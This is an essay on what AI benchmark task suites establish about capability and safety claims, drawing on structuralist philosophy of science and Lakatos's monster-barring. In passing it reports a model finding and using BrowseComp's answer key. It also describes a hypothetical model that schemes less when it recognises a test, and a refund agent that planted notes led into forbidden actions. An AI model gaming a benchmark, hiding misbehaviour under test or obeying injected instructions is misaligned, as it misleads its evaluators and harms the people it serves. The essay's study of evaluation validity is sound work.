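# What evaluation task suites fix about an AI capability or safety claim

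## What capability claims, safety claims and task suites are

An evaluation task suite is a declared set of problems that people give an AI system to find out what it can do or how it behaves. They report the results together, and a published suite is a benchmark. Developers, customers and regulators use suites to support capability claims and safety claims. A capability claim is a statement that a system can do a kind of thing under stated conditions, for example that a model can do a day's software work. A safety claim is a statement that a system cannot or will not cause a kind of harm under stated conditions, for example that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon. Legal duties can depend on suite results. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, point out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic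 risk, and that developers of high-risk models take on significantly more obligations.

Capability and safety claims both cover more cases than the evidence for them does. Nobody can test a model on every program that needs repair, for example, so someone has to choose which ones to test, and that choice affects what the claim means as well as whether it looks true.

### One task, from prompt to grade

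A task is one problem for an AI system, together with its starting materials, permitted tools and scoring rule. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) is a suite of 100 such tasks for coding agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files by themselves. One prompt is a 549-character message written like a note from one engineer to another. It describes a service that copies changes out of a Postgres database. The database keeps its log of changes until the service confirms that it has stored them. In production, the confirmations have stopped advancing, so the backlog grows for hours until someone restarts the service. Everything else looks healthy. The engineer notes that the trouble starts just after a transaction whose changes came in several fragments, and asks for a fix that sends confirmations only at transaction boundaries. The message names no files and gives no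 steps for reproducing the fault.

The agent gets a copy of the code in a sandbox with restricted internet access. It works through a harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the machine and returns the output. It produces a patch, a set of changes to the code. Experts write tests in advance that run the patched program and check its behaviour from the outside, since many different repairs could be correct. Further gates assess quality with a rubric, a check for bloat, and two language models that compare the patch with an expert's own solution and with the conventions of the surrounding code. According to Snorkel AI, when the same runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are scored both ways, 61.8% pass the correctness tests and 39.3% clear every gate.

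*Senior SWE-Bench (v2026.06)* (Ehrenberg, 2026) declares its suite in a numbered, dated version that names 50 of the 100 tasks. The company keeps the other 50 private so that models cannot learn the answers in training.

A score condenses the results into one number, and benchmarks compute it in different ways. *Zero2Repo* (2026), in which agents build whole code repositories from nothing, gives a submission 1 if it passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise, then averages over tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit instead. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.3% on its 100 tasks, but only 26.6% of the model's runs earn full marks, so reading 67.3% as the share of jobs finished would be a large overestimate.

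The number also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) states that a benchmark always measures a model together with its tools and scaffold. In July 2026, for example, about half of Snorkel AI's tasks had a solve rate of zero under the full set of gates. Each task also has a guided variant with extra hints, and in that setting agents solved all but about five.

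Every claim has a target domain, which is all the cases the claim covers, tested or not. Vrdoljak and colleagues choose a narrow one by asking whether an agent that gets a short ticket and works alone in an offline sandbox can produce a change that an expert maintainer's grader accepts. They decline to rank coding products or overall model quality. The claim that an agent "can repair software" has a far larger target domain.

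### Seventy out of a hundred

Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 software-repair tasks like the database one, each marked pass or fail on a single attempt. A bank then has a 101st task, a fault in its own payments code, which nobody connected with the suite has seen. What can anyone infer about this new task from the model's score of 70?

If the suite is a definition, the capability consists only in passing these hundred tasks. The model has it to degree 0.70, and there is no further fact about which the score could be wrong. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) similarly describes a passed test suite as first of all a local result within the inputs and pass criteria that the suite specifies. This reading is safe, but it tells us very little. If somebody adds the bank's task to the list, the meaning of "capability" changes.

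Most people who quote a score treat the suite as a sample of a larger domain. A score of 70% then estimates the model's success rate in that domain, and the bank's task has roughly a 70% chance of success (within an error margin) if it comes from the same draw. This requires a sampling frame (a list or rule from which the suite's makers drew their tasks) and a draw that did not favour some kinds of task over others. The makers of agent benchmarks often choose tasks for a different purpose. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 39 engineers worked on tasks, the final hundred came from 17 of them, and the last selection favoured tasks that current frontier models found difficult. This is a sensible way to build a test that separates strong models from one another, but a poor way to learn what share of a bank's ordinary tickets a model would close.

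The scoring rule has to carry over too. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines whether a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of 500 GitHub issues, means that a model can resolve 60% of real open-source issues. METR, an evaluation group, had four maintainers of the projects concerned review 296 AI-written patches. Because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a batch of human patches that had already been merged, METR adjusted for their strictness. The adjusted acceptance rate for the AI patches was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and METR thinks that better prompting would probably remove many of the problems. Still, a reader of the hypothetical 70 also needs to know what it is a percentage of and who judged success.

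A projection is an inference from tested cases to untested ones. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that each projection needs its own warrant. The same score may be good evidence about further items built from the same template but weak evidence about open-ended professional work. The bank's task is closer to the professional work.

A third use of the hundred tasks is as examples of what "software repair" means. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) counts illustrative examples, exact definitions and substantive descriptions among the ways to make a concept clear. If the tasks are examples, the claim covers the bank's task if it is enough like them. It seems to be, because in each case someone reports a fault in a large existing program, the cause is not obvious, and the repair must leave everything else working. A failure at the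 bank would therefore count against the claim, which it could not do if the suite were a definition. But the examples don't provide a probability of success or a rule for how much likeness is enough, so two people who agree about all hundred tasks can still disagree about whether repairing a forty-year-old mainframe program is similar enough to count.

People can easily switch between treating a task suite as a set of examples, a sample or a definition without noticing. In the claim "Our model repairs software, with 70% success", the suite's tasks are examples of what "repairs software" means and also the sample that the 70% comes from. If the model then fails on a bank's software, the developer can treat the suite as the definition and reply that the claim was only about the suite.

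### Can do it, usually does it, never does it

Claims also differ in logical form. "The model can do it at least once" is true if the model succeeds even once. "The model does it at rate r" is about a proportion, and "The model never does it" is about every case in the target domain.

The difference between "can" and "does" is large. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each model five times on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five attempts on only 9. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 36 and 15. So Opus 5.5 is ahead if one good attempt is enough, for example because a user can check several and keep the best, but Astra is ahead if every attempt has to be right.

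One success establishes the "at least once" claim, even if ninety-nine other attempts fail. The failures do affect the success rate. For this reason, *Position* (2026), a paper about AI systems that do science, treats five runs per prompt as enough to show that a behaviour can occur, but not how common it is.

A success supports a capability claim only if it demonstrates the claimed capability. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) discusses an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, working on the web-research benchmark BrowseComp, inferred which benchmark it was facing, found the answer key and used it. That run is proof of an impressive ability, though not quite of the web-research ability that BrowseComp is meant to test.

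A claim that a model never does something, by contrast, can be refuted by one counterexample but not established by any finite number of clean tests. One reason is that the next case may differ from all the tested ones. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges this about its own test battery, whose requirements range over unbounded sets of cases that no finite testing can exhaust. Even if the tests covered every case, chance could hide a failure, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt on different runs. If a model does some harmful thing in 1% of attempts, the probability that 100 independent attempts are all clean is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. More attempts lower that probability but never to zero, and however many come out clean, the failure rate may be too low for them to have revealed it. The exception is when the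 target domain is a short list of cases and the system always responds in the same way, which is true for few safety claims.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, gives an example with two claims about an agent that handles refunds. The first is that a note planted in the retrieved material cannot make the agent override refund policy. The agent takes a forbidden action in 3 of 20 tests, which refutes the claim. The second, more modest claim is that a check on the server stops refunds over the limit, with a failure rate of at most 10% at the upper end of the 95% interval. No such refund goes through in 25 forced attempts, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 13.7%, so the claim remains unresolved.

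A claim that a model "cannot" do something is a "never" claim. Saying that a model cannot help build a weapon means that no prompt, set of tools or amount of effort would get that help from it. A rule-out evaluation is a test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and therefore that an "at least once" claim is false. A single success would prove the "at least once" claim true, while failures only make it less plausible, and how much less depends on how hard the testers tried.

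### Which tasks are convenient

Anyone who hopes for a particular result has reason to prefer particular tasks, and the preference changes direction with the claim.

Easy tasks can make AI systems look more capable. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4% early on to 79.2% by December 2025 and 97% by September 2026. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, in October 2026, the best model earned full marks in 26.6% of its runs. Both benchmarks consist of changes to real code repositories and rely mainly on running tests. A developer could therefore report success "nearly always" or "about one time in four", depending on which benchmark it quotes.

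A low score supports a rule-out claim, but the model may have failed because it lacked a tool, ran out of time or met a broken grader, rather than because it lacks the dangerous skill. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests coding agents inside a game engine, counts crashes, missing results and timeouts as failures. Vrdoljak and colleagues discard and rerun attempts that hit the step or output limit. They also require task authors to investigate whenever a trial model scores zero five times, because a faulty grader would produce the same result. Counting a timeout as a failure is cautious when measuring capability, but in a rule-out evaluation it makes the model look safer than the evidence justifies. The guided variants at Snorkel AI suggest how much ability a score of zero can miss. If those tasks had involved weapon design, the unguided results would have been wrongly reassuring.

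A claim that a model behaves well is easiest to support when the test doesn't tempt the model to misbehave. Without planted notes, the refund agent could have kept a clean record without showing how it handles them. A test can also remove temptation if the model recognises it as a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found internal signs of such recognition on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations. They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical model that schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%, but would scheme 25% of the time in ordinary use because the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points.

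All of this can happen without bad faith, because tasks with clear answers are easier to grade, and calm scenarios are easier to write than ones that tempt a model to misbehave.

Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about the attribute its users say it measures, such as skill at repairing software. It is lower when the score changes for reasons unrelated to the attribute, or when the tasks omit part of the attribute. Measurement theorists disagree about whether validity is a property of a test or of an interpretation of its results.

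Salaudeen and colleagues add that testers need more evidence the wider the gap between what they measured and what they claim. Success on mathematical olympiad problems is reasonable support for the claim that a system can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker support for the claim that it reasons like a human expert. In the case of the 70 passes, the measurement covers a list of tasks that somebody drew up, while the claim covers all the repair work that anybody might ask for. How much does the declared set settle about what the claim means and whether it is true? And can anyone keep the choice of tasks honest when the people who make it often have a stake in the result?

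## How philosophers of science tie a theory to its intended applications

Physicists, like people who test AI systems, have to say which cases a general claim is about. Newton's second law says that the force on a body equals its mass times its acceleration. The equation does not refer to planets or pendulums, so someone who knew only this law could not tell whether an unexplained rainbow counts against it. In the 1970s some philosophers of science, known as structuralists, proposed that a theory includes the cases it is meant to apply to. They worked out in detail how those cases and the theory's equations depend on each other.

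The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in Physics* (2002) traces the structuralist school to a 1971 book by Joseph Sneed. Wolfgang Stegmüller, a German philosopher, adopted and popularised Sneed's approach. Wolfgang Balzer, Ulises Moulines and Sneed then wrote the standard exposition, *An Architectonic for Science* (1987). Most of the work stayed in Europe, and English-speaking philosophers largely ignored it.

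### A structure and the cases it is for

Before Sneed, Patrick Suppes had axiomatised theories by defining predicates. "Is a classical particle mechanics" is true of anything that satisfies Newton's axioms, just as "is a group" is true of anything that satisfies the axioms of group theory. Such a definition is enough for mathematics but not for physics, because an imaginary solar system with eleven suns can also satisfy Newton's axioms, and physicists don't intend the theory to describe it.

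Ernest Adams described a theory as a pair. Stegmüller, in *A Combined Approach to the Dynamics of Theories* (1978), calls the two parts a "characteristic property", which is the mathematical structure, and a set of "intended interpretations". Tuomela, in *On the Structuralist Approach to the Dynamics of Theories* (1978), writes the pair as ⟨M, I⟩. M contains every structure that satisfies the axioms, and I contains the systems the theory is meant to apply to. Two physicists can agree on M but disagree about which systems belong in I. The theory's claim about the world is that everything in I is also in M.

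Sneed kept the pair but saw that nobody could check the claim in this form. Suppose a physicist wants to check that a block on a spring obeys the second law. She can measure its position over time with a ruler and a clock. She also needs its mass, which she might find by colliding the block with another one and measuring how much each changes speed. But that method works only if the collision obeys the laws of mechanics, and to check that, she would need the masses again. Stegmüller concludes that the attempt ends in a circle or an infinite regress.

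Sneed calls a quantity theoretical with respect to a theory if every way of measuring it presupposes that the theory holds in some of its applications. On this criterion, mass and force are theoretical with respect to mechanics, but position is not. Rulers and clocks rely on theories of space and time, but a test is circular only when the description of a case relies on the theory being tested.

In his solution, physicists describe the intended applications without using the theory's own theoretical quantities. They also weaken the claim, from one about the block's actual mass and the actual force on it to the claim that there exist some mass and some force which, added to the recorded motion, would satisfy the law. Logicians call a claim of this weaker form a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey.

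Tuomela objects that Sneed's criterion depends on the measuring methods that existing textbooks happen to describe, so anyone could change a quantity's status almost overnight by writing a new physics book. This is a fair complaint about the definition, but people still need some such distinction so that they can pick out and describe a case before they decide whether the theory works there.

### Blocks and springs

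The encyclopedia illustrates the full apparatus with particles connected by springs that obey Hooke's law, so each spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch. In the simplest version, a spring connects a wall to a single block that slides without friction.

A potential model is a complete description of such a system in the theory's vocabulary. It lists the particles and springs, the masses, the stiffness of each spring, and the positions and forces at every moment. These values need not satisfy any law, so in one potential model the block sits motionless while a huge force pulls on it. Mechanics rules this out, but the description is still well formed. The class of all potential models is M_p.

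A model is a potential model that also satisfies the equation of motion. For the block, mass times acceleration must equal minus the stiffness times the stretch. The class of models, M, is much smaller than M_p.

A partial potential model is a potential model with the theoretical quantities removed. In the spring example, only the block's positions over time are left. The class of partial potential models is called M_pp.

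Constraints, C, are conditions that hold between models, so they can rule out a combination of potential models even when each one satisfies the laws. In this example, they require a block to have the same mass, and a spring the same stiffness, in every model where it appears.

Together these four make up the core, K = ⟨M_p, M_pp, M, C⟩. The encyclopedia's version also has links to other theories and "blurs", which are permitted margins of error. The domain of intended applications, I, is a set of partial potential models, the films of the systems the theory is for. *A classification scheme for interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (Krizek, 2018) quotes Sneed's description of I as "what the theory-element is about". The encyclopedia's intended applications for the spring theory include small rigid bodies on coil springs or rubber bands, and any mechanical system that vibrates with small amplitude.

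The core and the domain together form a theory-element, ⟨K, I⟩, the smallest unit that structuralists count as a theory. They represent larger theories as nets of these elements. In mechanics, Newton's second law is at the top of the net because it holds in every application, while Hooke's law belongs to a more specialised element further down because it holds only in some.

The theory-element's claim about the world is I ∈ A(K), which means that the set I is a member of A(K), the collection of all sets of films that can be completed. Completing a set means adding masses, forces and stiffnesses to each film so that every film becomes a model and the additions respect the constraints. The claim holds or fails for the set as a whole, because a film that can be completed by itself may be impossible to complete together with others.

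For example, the rate at which a block oscillates on a spring is proportional to the square root of the ratio of stiffness to mass. Suppose four films show block A making 20 oscillations a minute on spring s, block B making 10 on spring s, block A making 30 on spring t, and block B making 22 on spring t. Someone can complete any one of these films on its own with almost any mass, provided that she picks a stiffness to match.

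With the constraints added, B must have four times A's mass, because it oscillates half as fast on the same spring. Spring t must be 2.25 times as stiff as s, because A oscillates one and a half times as fast on t. B must therefore make 15 oscillations a minute on t. The fourth film shows 22, so it cannot satisfy the constraints together with the other three, and the claim is false if all four films are in I.

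Without constraints, the claim would have much less content, but still some. By Hooke's law, a lone block on a spring must move in a regular sine wave, so a film of it moving in jerks would refute the claim. With only the second law, the claim would lose even that content, because anyone could complete any film of smooth motion by giving each body a mass of one and defining the force as whatever acceleration the film records. This is why the encyclopedia warns that the second law may turn out to be little more than a definition. Adding only the constraint on masses would not help, since the forces would still be free. The claim gets its content from laws about particular forces and from constraints that carry a value found in one application over to the next.

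The same thing happens with real cases in mechanics. The moon is about sixty earth radii away, and its acceleration towards the earth is about 1/3,600 that of a falling stone. Physicists have to explain both accelerations using the same mass for the earth. If they could assign the earth a new mass for each case, they could learn nothing about the moon from the stone.

### Newton's list

Stegmüller holds that nobody supplies the whole of I, the set of intended applications, although the discussion so far has assumed that somebody does. In *Accidental ('Non-Substantial') Theory Change and Theory Dislodgement* (Stegmüller, 1976), he follows Wittgenstein's discussion of the word "game". Nobody can list every game or give a definition that fits all games and nothing else. But people can list some clear examples and admit another activity if it shares a significant number of properties with most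 of them.

Stegmüller ties a theory to its intended applications, the set I, by what he calls the method of paradigmatic examples. The theory's originator lists some applications, which form the set I₀, and other systems qualify by resembling many of the listed ones. I₀ always remains a subset of I, while the rest of I can grow or shrink as work on the theory goes on. Whether a failure is a good enough reason to shrink it is a separate question. For the spring theory, a coil spring would be an obvious member of I₀, a rubber band qualifies by resemblance, and scientists might disagree about a swaying footbridge. Stegmüller thinks this vagueness is impossible to remove but valuable, because it leaves scientists room to try a theory on new things.

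Stegmüller's main example is Newton. The list contains the solar system and parts of it, such as the earth with the moon and Jupiter with its moons. It also contains the tides, pendulums, and bodies falling freely near the earth's surface. According to Stegmüller, someone who excluded any of these from the theory's applications would not be a Newtonian.

According to this thesis, a theory remains the same theory over time only if it keeps both its basic core and I₀. Newtonians can disagree about which force laws hold in which systems, and can give up a force law that fails, and still share a theory. If they replace the core, they have a different theory. A physicist who keeps every equation but announces that they were never about pendulums also has a different theory, though Stegmüller does not forbid her from making that change.

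That seems right for pendulums and planets, but it is less obvious for the tides. A physicist who dropped the tides and kept everything else might strike most of her colleagues as a Newtonian with an unusual view of the tides. The rule gives a definite answer to when someone is no longer talking about the same theory, but it gives every entry on the list the same standing, although people may feel surer about some entries than others.

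Tuomela has a different worry, about Stegmüller's claim that I₀ is given as an explicit list of its members. He says that Newton named kinds of thing, such as pendulums and falling stones, rather than each individual one. He adds that in psychology the intended applications could hardly be particular acts of thinking by particular people. I think he must be right about Newton.

If a listed entry is "pendulums", someone still has to judge whether a swinging crane hook is one, so the listed part of I is vague too, although Stegmüller confined the vagueness to the outer part. The rule still holds, because a physicist who excludes pendulums altogether has changed the theory.

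### Why the examples do so much work

Structuralists wanted to make sense of the historian Thomas Kuhn, who had argued that scientists learn a field less from rules than from exemplars, solved problems that everybody in the field accepts. Sneed, Stegmüller and Kuhn met at a symposium in London, Ontario, in 1975. *Theory-Change as Structure-Change* (Kuhn, 1977), first published in 1976, contains Kuhn's comments on Sneed's formalism, and Tuomela reports that Kuhn strongly endorsed the structuralist account of his ideas.

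Kuhn's other writings explain why a list of examples matters. In *Kuhn's Paradigms*, Kindi quotes Kuhn's remark that a paradigm is there for "further articulation and specification under new or more stringent conditions". Scientists use it roughly as judges use a precedent, working out what the old case implies for a new one rather than repeating it.

McDowell, in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, cites an essay in which Kuhn calls scientific laws "law sketches" because their symbolic form depends on the problem. For a freely falling body, the force in Newton's second law is the body's weight. For a pendulum, it is only the component of the weight along the arc, which changes as the pendulum swings. A student who has memorised the general equation but never seen a worked problem may have no idea how to apply it to either case. Kuhn also thought that Ramsey sentences alone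 allow too many trivial interpretations, and that readers would have to collect a range of applications to make sense of them. For the structuralists, such a range belongs in I.

One example is rarely enough to teach someone how to apply a term. In a case that McDowell quotes, someone points to the moving needle of a galvanometer and says that its cause is called "electric charge". The learner still could not apply the term to a thunderstorm. Gravity or a bar magnet can also move the needle, so the learner needs negative examples too, which Stegmüller's I₀ does not include.

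### A task suite as a list of applications

Sneed and Stegmüller wrote about physics. The comparison with AI testing that follows is an addition to their account and not something they proposed.

A declared task suite corresponds to I₀, and the target domain corresponds to I. The Postgres fault is one of the hundred listed software-repair tasks, just as the tides are a listed application of Newton's theory. The fault in the bank's payments code is an unlisted candidate, which counts as part of the domain if it resembles many of the listed tasks.

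This makes a suite more exact as a set of examples, because the examples now set the minimum that the claim must cover. Suppose a developer claims that a model repairs software and uses the hundred tasks to explain what that means. The developer has then agreed to count all hundred as software repair, including those that the model fails. The developer may extend the claim to new kinds of fault, but dropping the database tasks produces a different claim, even if the wording in the press release stays the same. Snorkel AI numbers and dates its suite, which helps readers notice such a change.

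Tuomela's objection applies less to a suite than to Newton's list, because a suite's tasks are individual cases with their own files and tests, so nobody has to judge whether something is on the list. But Newton's list names kinds, and a reader can tell from the word "pendulums" which features matter. A hundred code repositories resemble one another in countless ways, and a reader can't tell from the list which similarities matter. Following Kuhn's galvanometer example, suite makers could partly remedy this by publishing some near misses, tasks that look like software repair but fall outside the claim. Moving a working program to a new database might be one.

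The rule that the set of intended applications, I, must not presuppose the theory also applies to task suites. Testers should be able to describe and score a task without assuming that the model has the capability in question. The Postgres task meets this condition because a person can read the test results without assuming anything about the agent's skill. A suite in which the model under test grades its own repairs would run into Sneed's circle, because the scores would be meaningful only if the model could already tell a working repair from a broken one, which is a large part of what the suite was supposed to find out.

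Using a separate language model as the judge is a milder case. The scores depend on the judge's abilities, much as measuring a block's motion from film depends on the clock. That is acceptable if somebody has checked the judge by other means, for instance by comparing its scores with those of human experts.

The requirement to use the same model, with the same elicitation, on every task plays the role of the constraints. If a tester picks a new prompt, set of tools and time limit for each task after seeing what works, the resulting score describes no system that a customer could buy. Each result is genuine, but together they don't support a claim about one thing, just as a physicist's results wouldn't if the physicist gave the earth a new mass for every application. A tester may still let the agent choose its own tools as it works, provided the system sold to customers has the same freedom.

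### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference is that a capability claim has nothing like Newton's laws. In the spring example, three films and a few lines of arithmetic determined what the fourth film had to show. No equation connects the Postgres fault to the bank's payments code, so the suite has to supply more of the claim's meaning than Newton's list did for his theory. A theory in physics is identified by both its core and its listed cases, while "can repair software" has only the cases and the ordinary meaning of the words.

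Test designers have something a little like a law in the Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exams. Each test-taker has one ability, each question has one difficulty, and the odds of a right answer equal the ability divided by the difficulty. Suppose model A solves task s half the time, model B solves it 80% of the time, and A solves task t 20% of the time. B's ability must then be four times A's, and B should solve t half the time. As with the blocks and springs, any single result fits the Rasch model, but four together can refute it.

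The results on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* give some reason to doubt that one number per AI system is enough. Claude Opus 5.5 led when a single good attempt was sufficient, and GPT-6 Astra led when every attempt had to be right. Under the Rasch model, the abler system is more likely to succeed on every task, so it should tend to lead on both measures. With only a hundred tasks, chance may explain part of the change in leader. Even if the Rasch model fitted perfectly, it would give no forecast for the bank's fault until somebody had estimated how difficult that fault is.

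The claim I ∈ A(K) is about all the intended applications at once, so a single film that does not fit makes it false. But a capability claim is usually a rate, so if a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, the 30 failures are consistent with the claim of a 70% success rate. In Stegmüller's stricter version of the account, the listed applications are ones where the originator had already applied the theory successfully, so Newton's list contains only successes. A suite, however, contains tasks that no model has solved yet, often by design.

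Moulines (2010), in *The Nature and Structure of Scientific Theories*, narrows this gap somewhat. He thinks there has probably never been a theory whose models all worked perfectly, and that scientists should judge theories by how many cases they cover and how well. Still, a 2% error in the predicted swing of a pendulum differs from a failure on 2% of pendulums. A physicist can often accept the first by widening the margin of error, but with the second she would look for what was peculiar about those pendulums. Safety claims of the form "the model never does this" are closer to the structuralist pattern, since a single counterexample refutes them too.

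Unlike the tides, a task can be defective. If its grader rejects correct repairs, keeping the task on the list would preserve the error, so the rule that listed cases always stay needs an exception for broken tasks. People will disagree about which tasks are broken, and a developer whose model has just failed a task is not an impartial judge of whether it is broken.

Finally, Newton drew up the list for his own theory, whereas AI developers often quote suites that other people built, and they can choose among several. If one person quotes SWE-bench Verified to show that AI agents nearly always succeed at software work, and another quotes *ExpertCrowd-SWE* to show that they usually fail, then on Stegmüller's account the two people don't contradict each other, because they started from different lists. Anyone who hears only the two sentences will think that they do.

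## Whether failed cases may be removed from a theory's domain

In Stegmüller's account, a theory's listed applications stay in its domain permanently, while the rest of the domain can grow or shrink. If the theory fails on an unlisted case, scientists could conclude either that it is wrong about that case or that it does not apply to it. Tuomela describes a principle, the autodetermination of the domain, that allows the second conclusion. Under this principle, scientists may decide whether an unlisted case belongs to a theory by seeing whether they can get the theory to work on it.

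Physicists have done something like removing failed cases from a theory's domain, and physics doesn't seem to have suffered, even though the practice sounds like cheating. A weather forecaster could get a perfect record in the same way, by deciding afterwards that the days she got wrong didn't count as weather.

### How light left particle mechanics

Newton hoped that his mechanics would cover light. He thought of a ray as a stream of tiny particles, and his laws of motion gave an explanation of why light bends when it enters water. The water pulls each particle straight down as it nears the surface, which increases its downward speed and leaves its speed along the surface unchanged. The particle's path therefore becomes steeper, as the path of real light does. Since the pull adds speed, the explanation makes a testable prediction that light travels faster in water than in air, and the angles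 of bending imply that it is faster by about a third.

If light is a wave, the same bending means it must travel more slowly in water than in air. Early in the nineteenth century, Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel used waves to explain the bright and dark bands that appear where two beams of light overlap, which were hard to explain if light was made of particles. In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the speed of light in air and water and found that it is slower in water. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell calculated from electrical measurements how fast an electromagnetic wave should travel. His result was within a few per cent of the measured speed of light, and he concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave.

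As Stegmüller points out, physicists did not then declare Newton's work invalid. They concluded that light does not consist of particles, so particle mechanics did not apply to it, and they went on using the theory for planets and pendulums. (Modern physics does describe light in terms of photons, but photons don't obey Newton's mechanics either.) This account simplifies the history, because many physicists, including Maxwell, kept trying to explain light waves as vibrations of a mechanical medium, the ether. Physicists thus stopped treating light as particles well before they gave up on explaining it mechanically.

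The experiments refuted the claim that light obeys particle mechanics, and Stegmüller accepts this. He counts it as a setback when scientists have to withdraw an application they had tried to add to a theory, and he says that every such setback results from the empirical refutation of a hypothesis. He attributes the failure to the researchers who tried to extend the theory rather than to the theory itself. Autodetermination therefore lets physicists keep particle mechanics, but their claim about light is still refuted.

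### Other ways for a theory to survive failure

According to Stegmüller, the theories of mathematical physics are immune to bad results in three ways, one of which is that a failed case can be withdrawn from the theory's domain. Only cases outside the list can be withdrawn, so Newtonians could withdraw light but not the planets.

He gives most weight to a different source of immunity, the special laws a theory needs for particular applications. Newton's second law, for example, has to be combined with a law about some force, such as gravity. If one force law fails, physicists can look for another. There are infinitely many possible force laws, so no finite number of failures can prove that none would work.

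Mercury's orbit is a good example, though not one Stegmüller uses. The whole orbit slowly turns, about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers looked for an unseen planet that might be pulling on Mercury. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance slightly faster than Newton's inverse-square law predicts. Both ideas failed, but a determined Newtonian could always hope for another. Stegmüller, borrowing a comparison from Kuhn, likens a scientist who blames the theory at this point to a poor carpenter who blames his tools.

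That leaves the possibility that the fundamental law itself fails on a listed case. Stegmüller thinks this cannot happen in mathematical physics, because the fundamental law alone rules out so little. As the springs example showed, anyone can find masses and forces that satisfy Newton's second law when no other law restricts the choice. In 1978 Stegmüller wrote that nobody had ever described data that would falsify the second law.

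Physicists did eventually replace Newton's mechanics. Stegmüller holds that they keep a flawed theory until a better one is available. He also denies that they must give it up after a particular number of failures, because any such number would be arbitrary.

An AI developer whose model fails a task can always say that a better prompt would have worked. This is a fair reply if the claim is only that the model can do the task at least once. But it doesn't defend a claimed success rate, because that rate describes how often the model succeeds with the prompts and tools specified in the claim.

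Stegmüller sketches optional advice for scientists, in which they change the unlisted part of the domain only near the end, after searching for new special laws and constraints. He also imagines difficulties that might last for generations before a community gives up on an application. But he insists that this is only advice and that a scientist who ignores it makes no mistake, so his account allows someone to drop an unlisted case at the first sign of trouble.

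### Popper's stratagems and Lakatos's monsters

Karl Popper thought that a theory belongs to science only if some possible observation would refute it. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, he admitted that one can rescue any theory by adding a hypothesis made up for the purpose, changing a definition, or doubting the experimenter's competence. These moves, which he called conventionalist stratagems, break no rule of logic, so he proposed that scientists decide not to use them. He allowed useful changes of definition, provided that scientists treat the result as a modified theory and test it again.

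By that standard, particle mechanics without light was a modified theory, while for Stegmüller it was the same theory with a smaller domain. This difference is partly verbal, because both can agree that the experiments refuted the claim about light. In his book on theory change, Stegmüller also held that a change in a theory's range changes the meaning of its theoretical terms, such as "force". Tuomela rejects this, since even a new technological application could then change what the word means. He seems right. "Force" can keep its meaning after physicists drop light from the theory's domain, as can "software repair" after a developer drops a task. But in both cases the claim now covers less, so fewer results could show it to be false.

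A more serious disagreement is over what scientists should commit to beforehand. Popper wanted them to expose their theories to refutation as much as possible. Stegmüller takes this to mean that they should set sharp criteria for what belongs to a theory's domain and reject the theory if it fails there.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos showed what can go wrong when people set a theory's domain after finding cases that fail. His *Proofs and Refutations* (published as articles in 1963 and 1964 and as a book in 1976) is a dialogue in which an imaginary class discusses a conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The conjecture is that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. For example, a cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

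A pupil then describes a solid cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. It has twice as many corners, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil, Delta, protests that this is a monster, not a polyhedron, and now defines a polyhedron as a connected surface made of polygons. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, so it no longer counts. The class responds with two tetrahedra (pyramids with triangular faces) joined along one edge, which form a connected surface but give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at each edge, which rules out the shared edge, where four meet. Later someone proposes a picture frame with mitred corners, which gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and Delta has to adjust the definition again.

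Lakatos calls this monster-barring. Delta's definitions are clear and might even be good ones, but Delta introduces each just after a counterexample appears. Each definition excludes the latest counterexample, so nothing can ever refute the conjecture. The definitions also don't explain why the sum is 2 for a cube and 4 for the hollow one.

The teacher in the dialogue has a better method, which starts from a proof of the conjecture. In the proof, one imagines that the surface of the polyhedron is thin rubber, cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat. This works for the cube but not for the hollow cube, which has two separate surfaces, or the picture frame, which has a hole through the middle. The teacher therefore restricts the theorem to polyhedra that can be stretched flat in this way. This restriction also removes the awkward cases, but the proof gives a reason for removing them,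 and anyone can apply the rule to a new solid without first working out the sum.

A cube with a hollow in the shape of the picture frame shows the difference. It has 24 corners, 44 edges and 22 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 2, as the conjecture predicts. Delta would have no reason to call it a monster, but the teacher's rule still excludes it because it cannot be stretched flat.

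### Does it help that physicists do it?

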